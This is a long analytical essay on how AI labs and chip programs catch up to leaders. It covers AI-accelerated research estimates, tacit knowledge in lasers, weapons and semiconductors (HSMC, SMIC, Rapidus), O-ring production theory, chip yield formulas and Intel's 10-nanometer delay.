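### Data, model design and scale

If the leader's advantage is mostly in its software, a follower needs to know what that software consists of. Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. At tenfold a year, a lab whose methods are six months out of date needs √10, or about 3.2, times as much training compute to build an equally good model. Across Epoch AI's range, it would need between 1.4 and 7 times as much.

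These estimates have a flaw that matters especially for execution. One of Epoch AI's statistical models assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and that correcting it could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. Epoch AI's author conceded that the objection might be devastating.

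Much of the progress probably comes from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published language model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on every combination of design and text collection, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements hardly depended on each other, and a formula that adds their effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

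The experiments stopped at 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also point out that better designs both saved compute and made very large training runs possible. Such runs tend to break down, and much of the work on model design went into overcoming this, a benefit that tests on small models can't show.

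A follower can buy some of this data from specialist firms, and purchased data is an input, like chips and staff. But although public collections of text, filters and model designs are free, a lab still has to find the mix that works for its own model. Finding it takes many experiments and is closer to execution than to an input.

Some methods also show their full benefit only at scale. In a comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A lab with a small cluster might test such a method, see little benefit and drop it, while a lab with a large cluster would discover its value. The production function treats compute and effectiveness as separate terms, but in such cases effectiveness depends partly on compute, so part of what looks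 like better judgment at a rich lab may result from its having more chips.

### When AI does the research

The estimates so far all assume that people do the research, but AI now does a good deal of it at the leading labs. The best outside evidence on how this affects progress comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

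METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

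Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR itself was very unsure of it.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result to estimate the speed-up needed. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software progress has to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

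The same reasoning in the other direction shows how a large speed-up in engineering can produce a smaller speed-up in overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's visit, estimated that engineering was 1.6 times faster and overall AI progress 1.15 or 1.2 times faster.

Tadepalli accepts that progress has sped up but disputes how much of the speedup AI caused. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but his argument concerns research compute. If AI makes researchers k times as productive, they have k times as many ideas to test, and the lab has a strong incentive to give them k times the research compute. Progress then rises by a factor of k^0.55 × k^0.45, which equals k. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% figure attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

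Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic could expand research compute as fast as it wanted at a steady price. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026, so Anthropic may well have expanded less than the argument assumes. Whether to credit progress to compute or labour is also partly an accounting choice, since Tadepalli himself says the extra compute was worth buying because AI had made the researchers more productive. But the distinction has practical consequences for a lab that is behind. If AI quadruples the lab's labour and it can't get more research compute, its progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If its research compute also quadruples, its progress rises fourfold.

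Under another explanation, AI labor would have contributed much less to the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from this method a year later. Epoch AI also finds that the best score on its index began growing almost twice as fast in 2024, around the rise of reasoning models and before coding agents could have helped much.

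METR allowed that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and it saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. But the public data isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration is largely successful catch-up, and its rivals have less reason to fear that it will keep pulling away.

### Whether AI labor narrows the gaps

A lab that executes badly might now be able to buy what it lacks. The argument needs four premises:

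1. AI models do a large share of the work of AI research.
2. Any lab can buy models about as good as the ones the leaders use themselves.
3. The work these models do well is work that weak labs do badly.
4. A weak lab can put the models to good use without first becoming a strong one.

METR's assessment supports the premise about AI's share of the work, at least at Anthropic. The idea that AI is good at what weak labs lack also has some support. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing them. AI can also write the software and run the tests. It is less clear that AI would help a lab choose what to build, or persuade an executive to stop a project he has promised to investors.

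Using the models well may be the most doubtful step. Indian weaving mills that received only advice changed much less than those that also received months of help. Similarly, a lab can subscribe to an excellent model and still leave its researchers waiting weeks for chips.

The gap between labs also depends on whether AI adds to a lab's own labor or multiplies it. Suppose one lab's staff do 10 units of work and another's do 5, and both buy AI that does 90 units by itself. The totals are 100 and 95, so the twofold gap almost disappears. If the AI instead makes every employee ten times as productive, the totals are 100 and 50, and the gap is still twofold. Whitfill and Wu model AI as additional workers. Estimates of "uplift", such as the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff, treat it as a multiplier, which seems the better description while people still direct the work. The additive case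 becomes more realistic as AI needs less direction, but running the extra workers takes compute, which favors the labs that have the most.

### Whether unreleased models widen them

For now, other labs cannot buy models as good as the leaders' own, because the leaders use models internally before selling them and may never sell some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it includes recent internal models. If the leaders have better models and those models speed up research, they will get the next generation sooner, and their lead will grow unless rivals can copy the results.

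Researchers can measure how much a better model helps, at least on a small scale. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If that held for all of a lab's research, a rival stuck with the older model would need about twice the leader's research compute to keep pace, using the 0.55 and 0.45 exponents. It surely doesn't hold for all research, because this was a pilot with one well-defined task, and current models are particularly good at making programs run faster.

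Small differences in pace add up. If a leader moves at twice the old speed for a year, and a follower that started level moves at one and a half times the old speed, the follower ends the year where the leader was three months earlier. A follower that began the year four months behind would end it five months behind, even though it was improving faster than ever. If both kept up those speeds, it would reach the six-month limit after another four months.

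The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that rivals can't copy the leader. A published method or a departing researcher can save a follower months of experiments. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals also lose very little if the leader sells each model within weeks of first using it.

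So far, the widening argument is somewhat stronger for the gap between the leaders and everyone else. METR's estimate is 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 with all developers included, as we would expect if Anthropic were pulling away. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Among the followers, who can all buy the same released models, AI labour is more likely to even out differences in engineering skill. The remaining differences between them will then come from research compute and the decisions they still leave to people.

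## Knowledge that money does not buy, tested on domestic chip programs

A follower can shorten its lag by copying the leader, but some know-how is hard to copy because nobody has written it down, and perhaps nobody could. This is called tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) traces the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. People acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work, often beside someone who can already do it. For example, Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how well a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and they succeeded only after scientists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other.

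The follower also needs absorptive capacity, the ability to make sense of results from elsewhere. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set out this idea in a 1990 article. They argued that a company's own research builds this ability as well as producing results. A company that stops doing research in a field may later be unable to tell which outside ideas are worth buying.

### Copying a laser and a bomb

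*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how one skill spread between laboratories. In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a new kind of high-pressure gas laser. It was fairly small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to, in Britain or North America, had built it from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls and people who moved between them. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser also failed.

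Secrecy was part of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. A secret is easier to buy than tacit knowledge, since a rival may need to hire only one person who knows it.

But the laboratories that had working lasers often didn't know what made them work. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine the electrodes couldn't do it. Meanwhile a British laboratory had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had a working laser with electrodes made from lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimates that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

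Collins says this field probably illustrated his point unusually well, because it was new and nobody had learned the skill as a student. People also write more down as a technology ages. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although one laboratory that used the article began by telephoning its authors. A follower should therefore find an old frontier easier to reach than the current one.

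MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design also depends on tacit knowledge. They suggest that if designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them. They recount in *The Independent* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory set up to design the first atomic bomb, because the work would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

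An American experiment from the 1960s suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory gave three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of the subject, access only to unclassified information. They produced a credible design, but they did not have to build it, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The two cases are consistent if most of the tacit knowledge lies in building something rather than designing it.

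### Whether complex weapons are harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) use both ideas to attack the common belief that rising powers can save time and money by copying. A copier has an advantage only if it can cheaply build the industry it needs and the innovator's know-how spreads quickly. They argue that complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Five hundred components can form about 125,000 pairs, and 300,000 can form about 45 billion. In most pairs, the components never affect each other, but engineers have to find out in which pairs they do.

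They compare two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, yet it matched the design within three to five years and surpassed it in some respects. Its steel and chemical companies already had much of the necessary knowledge.

China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. China had far more help than Germany. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China obtained the wreck of one that crashed in Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. The J-20 took about twenty years to develop, as long as the American F-22. It entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, with weaker engines. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates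 that each J-20 cost 16–30% less than an F-22, but they put the saving at 14–20%.

Even the original maker can lose tacit knowledge. The United States repeatedly failed to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads because it had few records of the process and most of the staff who knew it had left. It succeeded after ten years and more than $90 million in spending.

The Soviet Union is a less clear example, because money could buy at least part of what it lacked. Its spies learned how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Gilli and Gilli treat this as a lack of absorptive capacity. In the early 1980s, however, the Soviet Union secretly bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, the Japanese electronics company.

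In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), the Gillis say the most common objection is that a state with enough political will can find a way. They reply that some production skills take long experience to acquire, however much a government wants them. This seems right about timing, but it leaves open whether determined states eventually acquire those skills.

A more damaging problem is that the two cases differ in more than their date. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, whereas China in the late 1990s had made combat aircraft only from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. China may have taken longer because it started further behind, rather than because modern weapons are harder to copy. This weakens the historical claim but not the point about absorptive capacity.

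Some of the evidence is also thin. Little information about the J-20's radar and software is public, so Gilli and Gilli infer that both are poor partly from China's trouble with engines and flight controls.

Later events support the argument about delay but count against reading it as a claim that the barrier is permanent. Gilli and Gilli wrote in their article that China was not destined to fail. According to 19FortyFive, a defense news site, China began moving the J-20 to domestic engines in 2019, the year the article came out. Two new Chinese combat aircraft appeared at the end of 2024, and The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025) argues that they should end the idea that China merely copies.

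### The collapse of Wuhan Hongxin

Commentators often cite Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) as proof that money can't buy know-how. The company began in November 2017 as a joint venture between a private Beijing firm, which held 90%, and the government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) puts the planned investment at 128 billion yuan, 52 billion for the first stage and 76 billion for the second.

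TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported that HSMC wanted two production lines, one for 14-nanometer chips and one for 7-nanometer chips, each processing 30,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips. The nanometer figures are names for generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer generation. In 2017 no mainland Chinese company could make either kind of chip.

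HSMC recruited from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. In the summer of 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had run TSMC's research and development, as chief executive. Nikkei Asian Review's *Over 100 TSMC Engineers Poached by Chinese Mainland Rivals* (2020) reported that HSMC and a second start-up, QXIC, had each hired more than 50 former TSMC employees. HSMC offered some of them 2 to 2.5 times their total pay at TSMC.

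Chiang's reputation also got the company a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on wafers, from the Dutch manufacturer ASML. HSMC held a ceremony when the machine arrived in December 2019. A month later the company mortgaged it, still unused, for about 580 million yuan.

The Chinese news site 36Kr then investigated the founders, and *Billion Dollar Heist* (Boyd, 2021) translated its report. One founder had used a false name and carried business cards that described him as a vice-president of TSMC. The chairwoman had previously sold liquor and traditional medicine. The private partners had promised 1.8 billion yuan, but 36Kr found that they had paid none of it when the venture began.

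HSMC gave the contract to build its factory to a firm that had never built a chip plant, and reused the drawings of an older factory. (Boyd's translation attributes the drawings to TSMC, while *Out of bargaining chips*, Gan's English version of the investigation, attributes them to the Shanghai chipmaker SMIC.) The engineers found that the floor was not level and the ceiling was too low for the lithography machine.

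Construction had largely stopped by the end of 2019, when a court suspended HSMC's right to use the land during a dispute with an engineering firm. Chiang resigned in June 2020. The district government disclosed the funding gap in July and took full control of the company in November. HSMC had made no chips when it told its remaining employees, more than 240 people, to resign in February 2021. In *China's semiconductors*, Zhang (2021) describes visiting the site that March and finding bare bricks, exposed steel and a few former employees seeking compensation.

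### Fraud, missing money and missing skill

A lack of money is enough to explain why HSMC produced nothing. Even an honest company with excellent engineers could not have finished the plant with the funding HSMC had. According to official figures, that funding was 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019, which was 12% of the full plan and less than a third of what the first stage needed.

What happened to that money is less clear. Gan reports 36Kr's estimate that 12.4 billion yuan should still have been in the company's accounts in mid-2020, when the company had little more than 10 million. This suggests that most of the money had been diverted. But Gu Wenjun, an analyst at the research company ICwise, told TechNode that HSMC did not seem to have received as much as it claimed, so some of the missing money may never have reached the company.

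HSMC's plant never ran, so the company never tested whether its engineers could reproduce what they had done at TSMC. The little evidence about their skill is favorable. According to 36Kr, ASML's inspectors called the engineers the best team they had seen in mainland China. The case therefore can't show that engineers who leave TSMC can't take its knowledge with them.

The people in charge of HSMC clearly lacked know-how. When an employee asked why the company did not start with something easier, a founder answered that a company making 65-nanometer chips would be worth 8 billion yuan, and one making 14-nanometer chips 120 billion. The engineers could see that the building was unusable, but the company had already built it.

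The district government couldn't judge the plan either. A neighboring district had backed a successful memory-chip company, and Dongxihu wanted one of its own. People who knew the industry could easily tell that the project wasn't credible. "No one believed that it would be a success," Gu said. HSMC is a good example of weak absorptive capacity, mostly among its funders.

NPR's *A Cautionary Tale For China's Ambitious Chipmakers* counts HSMC among six multibillion-dollar chip projects that failed within two years. HSMC and two of the others, Tacoma and Dehuai, got state money by promising to match it with private investment that never came. Tacoma raised 250 million of the 2.5 billion yuan it had promised. A forecaster who uses an announced budget will therefore sometimes start from a number ten times too high.

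### What SMIC had that HSMC lacked

SMIC is a better test because it also hired from TSMC but had factories where those people could work. Richard Chang founded it in 2000, after TSMC bought his previous company, and brought many TSMC employees with him. TSMC sued SMIC twice over trade secrets, and the companies settled in 2005 and 2009.

In 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a former research manager at TSMC who had also worked for Samsung, as joint chief executive. Two years later SMIC was selling 14-nanometer chips. HSMC had planned to begin with 14-nanometer chips, but SMIC had spent nearly two decades working through older generations before making them. An industry source told Caixin that SMIC also had around ten machines like the one HSMC celebrated.

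Chiang became SMIC's vice-chairman in December 2020, six months after he left HSMC. He stayed for less than a year, so he can't take much credit for what SMIC did next. But a forecaster can learn little from a famous name alone, since Chiang joined both HSMC, which was an empty shell, and SMIC, which already sold chips.

The table compares the years in which TSMC and SMIC began producing each generation in volume, except where it says otherwise.

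| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 nm (TSMC) and 14 nm (SMIC) | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 in small numbers, 2023 in phones | 3 to 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025, with less densely packed circuits | at least 5 years |

SMIC has not announced its newest processes, so the dates for them come largely from TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart. In 2022 it identified SMIC's 7-nanometer process in a chip for mining bitcoin, and in December 2025 it found a more advanced version in a Huawei phone. It judged that version well short of the 5-nanometer chips that TSMC and Samsung make. TSMC was by then starting volume production of 2-nanometer chips.

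By these dates, SMIC has advanced at roughly the leader's pace but has not narrowed the gap. Experience and hiring were enough for it to keep up that pace, while HSMC achieved much less.

SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, suggests that the company learns from practice. The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips, which SMIC makes, had risen to almost 40% from about 20% a year earlier. If the figures are right, SMIC nearly doubled the number of working chips it got from each wafer in a year, on a process it had already been running for some time.

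The widening gap at 5 nanometers is harder to interpret. The most advanced chips need machines that print with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells them. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it to ship any to China. SMIC instead uses older machines to print a single layer in several passes, which adds steps and chances for error. Weak execution may contribute to SMIC's lag, but so does the lack of EUV machines, which it cannot buy at any price.

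### Memory chips and a home-made EUV machine

China's memory makers have come closer to the frontier. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), the company that Dongxihu's officials envied, makes flash memory, which stores data in stacked layers of cells. Its chips went from 64 layers in 2019 to 232 in late 2022, when it was among the first companies to sell chips with more than 200. CXMT, based in Hefei, makes working memory for computers. It started with documents and patents from Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009. By the end of 2024, CXMT was selling memory that met the current standard, about three years after the leaders began making chips of similar density.

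Flash memory depends less on the finest lithography than processors do, so export controls on EUV machines have hurt YMTC less than SMIC. A memory maker also produces huge numbers of nearly identical chips, which gives its engineers more practice on the same process. These differences could explain why YMTC did better than SMIC even if the two companies were equally well managed.

YMTC also shows that financial trouble does not always lead to technical failure. NPR reports that its parent company, Tsinghua Unigroup, defaulted in December 2020 on bonds worth nearly $2.5 billion. YMTC, which unlike HSMC had a working process, kept its factory running and reached the 200-layer generation two years later.

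China is also trying to remove the lithography barrier. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target was working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first EUV prototype to machines that chipmakers used for commercial products.

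The report is good evidence that a country can acquire difficult knowledge from abroad by hiring people who have it. It does not show how much time China will save, because the prototype is not yet precise and reliable enough to run day after day in a factory, and that part of the work took ASML longest. But China already knows that the approach works and can hire people who remember what failed, so ASML's two decades are more of a rough upper limit than a forecast.

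### Rapidus and the value of a license

Japan is testing whether a country can return to the frontier of chipmaking by licensing technology. Rapidus, founded in August 2022 with backing from eight large Japanese companies, plans to make 2-nanometer chips in Hokkaido. Japan's chipmakers had stopped developing new generations of processor manufacturing at about 40 nanometers, so Rapidus plans to skip several generations that SMIC went through one by one.

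Rapidus gets its process from IBM, which demonstrated a 2-nanometer chip in 2021. Besides receiving documents under the agreement, Rapidus has sent about 150 engineers to work alongside IBM's researchers in Albany, New York. If Collins is right about how skills spread, working with those researchers is the valuable part of the deal.

But IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015, so it has never manufactured this process in large volumes and can't teach Rapidus how to do so. Rapidus will have to learn for itself how to keep the yield high over thousands of wafers, and it has no recent generation of its own chips to learn from.

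So far Rapidus has kept to its main dates. It installed its first EUV machine in December 2024, started a pilot line in April 2025 and announced in July that it had made working 2-nanometer transistors. Mass production is due in 2027, about two years after TSMC's. Working transistors are an achievement for a three-year-old company, but they are little evidence of yield, because a chip needs billions of transistors that all work together.

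Rapidus's success could still depend on money. The Japanese government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen by the end of 2025 and planned to raise its support to around 2.9 trillion. Rapidus estimates that it will need more than 7 trillion yen by the early 2030s. Private companies contributed only a small part of the funding in the early years, though about thirty of them invested more than 160 billion yen in February 2026. Rapidus needs customers even more than investors, because it needs large orders to run enough wafers to learn from.

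If Rapidus misses its 2027 target by a year, critics will probably blame missing tacit knowledge. Poor yield from a fully equipped plant with steady funding would support that explanation, but a delay caused by late equipment, unpaid subsidies or a lack of orders would not.

### Reading a hiring wave or a license

A hiring wave is weak evidence that a program will succeed, because programs that fail also hire. Both HSMC and SMIC recruited heavily from TSMC. Forecasters can express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the program will succeed divided by the probability of seeing it if the program will fail. As a hypothetical example, if eight in ten successful programs and six in ten failed ones hire a rival's experts at high pay, the likelihood ratio is only 8/6, or about 1.3.

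The conditions recruits find when they arrive are more informative. Experts can pass on a skill if they have a working plant, colleagues who know the previous generation and the authority to change the plan. High pay on its own is ambiguous. It may even be a bad sign if good engineers would not otherwise believe in the project, but sound companies in a hurry also pay well. Bruyas (2026) reports in *Chip giant TSMC hikes salaries as Asia faces engineer drain* that Chinese chipmakers were still offering multiples of Taiwanese salaries in April 2026, when TSMC raised pay for its best performers by up to 9%.

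A license deserves more weight when the seller runs the same process at scale and lets the buyer's staff work in its plant than when the buyer receives only patents and drawings. Even a good license mainly helps the buyer get started faster, because the buyer still has to raise its own yield and then develop the next generation. A license does not have to lead to permanent dependence, since Samsung and TSMC both began with foreign technology and later overtook the companies that supplied it.

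### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Knowledge spreads much faster in AI than in chipmaking. SMIC has usually been about four years behind TSMC, while the Chinese AI developers in Epoch AI's index were five to eight months behind the leader in spring 2026. Moonshot was within five months of the leader three years after it was founded, when a new chip company might still be installing its machines.

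One reason is that AI developers give away more of the product. A published paper can describe a method well enough for others to test it, and open weights let anyone run and modify a finished model. Customers who buy access to a model can also use its answers to train a different one, even if the seller's terms forbid it, whereas TSMC's customers can examine a chip's structure but can't use the chip to make another.

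Practice also takes less time in AI. A chipmaker waits months for a wafer to pass through hundreds of steps, while an AI researcher can try out an idea on a small model in a day. Someone who copies a training program also gets the same program, whereas two laser builders with the same drawings made different lasers. And a single AI employee probably carries a larger share of the relevant knowledge, because far fewer people design a training run than a fighter jet. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, according to Gilli and Gilli, so a defector could take only a fraction of the project's knowledge.

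Some barriers remain because open weights do not include the data, the failed experiments or the reasons for the developers' choices, and the leading labs publish less than they used to. Like the laser articles, their papers can claim a result without giving enough detail to reproduce it. The labs keep much of this knowledge secret, but a rival can get it by hiring the right person.

Judgment about large training runs is a better candidate for tacit knowledge in AI. Some methods behave differently at scale, so staff can't learn this judgment from small models, and a lab can afford few full-size attempts. A follower that has read every paper may still lose several months to a failed run that an experienced team would have stopped in the first week. That delay is small by the standards of chipmaking, but it would matter a great deal for a forecast with a six-month threshold.

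## Why one weak part can sink a program

A single mistake in a large training run can waste everyone else's work. The O-ring theory in economics is about work of this kind, and is named after the rubber seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because cold weather made these seals malfunction.

### The O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a production function in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply each other:

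y = k^a × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here y is expected output, k is capital, a is its exponent and n is the number of tasks. Each q is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after one task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who takes 5% off the value of every product. B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everybody worked perfectly. The model assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent.

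Because the qualities multiply, one weak task can ruin a product even when the average quality is high. If a product takes ten tasks and each has a quality of 0.905, it keeps 37% of its value. If nine tasks are perfect and one has a quality of 0.05, the average is still 0.905, but the product keeps only 5% of its value. Hiring more people doesn't help because, in the model, a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. The firm can only run the whole process more often, at the same rate of failure.

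A long process needs extremely reliable steps. If each of 500 steps works 99% of the time, all 500 work in the same run only 0.7% of the time (0.99^500). At 99.9% each, they all work about 61% of the time.

An improvement in one step is also worth more when the other steps are good. Suppose an engineer raises one step from 99% to 99.9%. The factory gets about six more working products per 100,000 started if the other 499 steps are at 99%, but about 550 more if they are at 99.9%. Kremer concludes that firms with good people in every other job will bid the most for the next one, so the best workers end up together. A lagging lab that hires a single star may get far less out of her than the leader would.

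The weak part may also belong to a supplier. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, by the economist Charles Jones, applies the idea to whole economies, where a problem at any point in a production chain can greatly reduce output. Soviet computer makers, for instance, had to accept faulty peripherals.

### Why large chips punish a weak manufacturer

Chipmaking fits the model well. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) estimates an ordinary chip's yield by multiplying the yields of four stages: wafer, die (the piece of silicon that becomes the chip), packaging and testing.

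Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, derive a simple formula for the die. Suppose a chip has n components, each has a small probability p of being faulty, and any fault ruins the chip. The chip works with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np). The exponent np is the average number of faults per chip, or the chip's area times the density of defects:

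yield = exp(−area × defect density)

*Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm* (Cutress, 2020) gives two realistic defect densities. It reports that TSMC had 0.09 defects per square centimeter on its 7-nanometer process three quarters after volume production began, and it describes anything below 0.5 as usually good. The small chip in the table is about the size of a phone processor. The large one is Nvidia's H100, which has an area of 8.14 square centimeters according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025). The H100 is close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

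| Chip | Yield at 0.09 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Better manufacturer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1 cm² | 91% | 61% | 1.5 times |
| Large, 8.14 cm² | 48% | 1.7% | 28 times |

A wafer has room for 72 chips the size of an H100. The better manufacturer would get about 35 working chips from it, and the weaker manufacturer about one. A company that could stay in business selling phone chips might therefore have almost nothing to sell to an AI lab. SMIC's yield on Huawei's AI chips was reportedly almost 40% in early 2025, which would be terrible for a phone chip but is much less bad for a large chip.

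The formula underestimates yields for large chips because defects cluster. When some chips have several defects, more of the others have none. Bogdanov and colleagues give a version that accounts for clustering, yield = (1 + λ/c)^(−c), where λ is the average number of faults per chip and a lower c means more clustering. With c = 2, the two manufacturers' yields on the large chip are 54% and 11%. The better manufacturer's advantage falls from 28 times to about 5 times, which is still far larger than its advantage on the small chip.

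Designers can also keep a defect from ruining a chip. The American company Cerebras makes a chip that takes up most of a wafer. Kundu and colleagues expect about 46 defects on each one, so the simple formula gives a yield of practically zero. Cerebras can still sell the chips because each has 900,000 tiny cores, and switching off the faulty ones disables about 2 of its 46,225 square millimeters.

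Another solution is to make two half-size dies, test them and join the good ones. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, 13% of the halves would work, compared with 1.7% of the full-size chips. But joining them adds steps that can fail. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) cites research in which more than 99.99% of electrical connections worked, but each die needed over 2,000 of them, so only 81% of the dies had every connection working.

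### Intel's 10-nanometer delay

Intel's trouble with its 10-nanometer process is hard to blame on a missing input. In the early 2010s Intel had the most advanced chip factories in the world. It spent about $12 billion on research and development in 2015, several times as much as TSMC, although Intel's figure also covered chip design.

Intel originally planned 10-nanometer production for 2015. In July 2015 it moved the date to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 it moved volume production to 2019. It shipped one 10-nanometer laptop processor in 2018, in small numbers and with the graphics section switched off. Laptop chips arrived in volume in the second half of 2019, about four years after the original date. TSMC had started volume production of its comparable 7-nanometer process in 2018.

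Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, when a new generation usually doubles the number. To do this without EUV machines, it changed several things at once. It printed the finest wires with quadruple patterning, which turns each printed line into four. It replaced copper with cobalt in the thinnest layers of wiring, and placed electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of the transistor, where a small misalignment could cause a short circuit. If four new techniques each had an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance of all four being ready would be only 41%. The techniques also interact, so when a test chip fails, engineers have to work out which combination caused it.

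Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors in April 2018 that the company had tried to do a little too much, and that the many patterning steps were causing defects. His successor, Bob Swan, said in 2019 that Intel had set itself harder targets partly because it had succeeded against the odds before, even though progress was getting more difficult. For the next generation, Intel planned only to double transistor density. Neither published yields for each step, so outsiders can't tell which technique caused the most problems.

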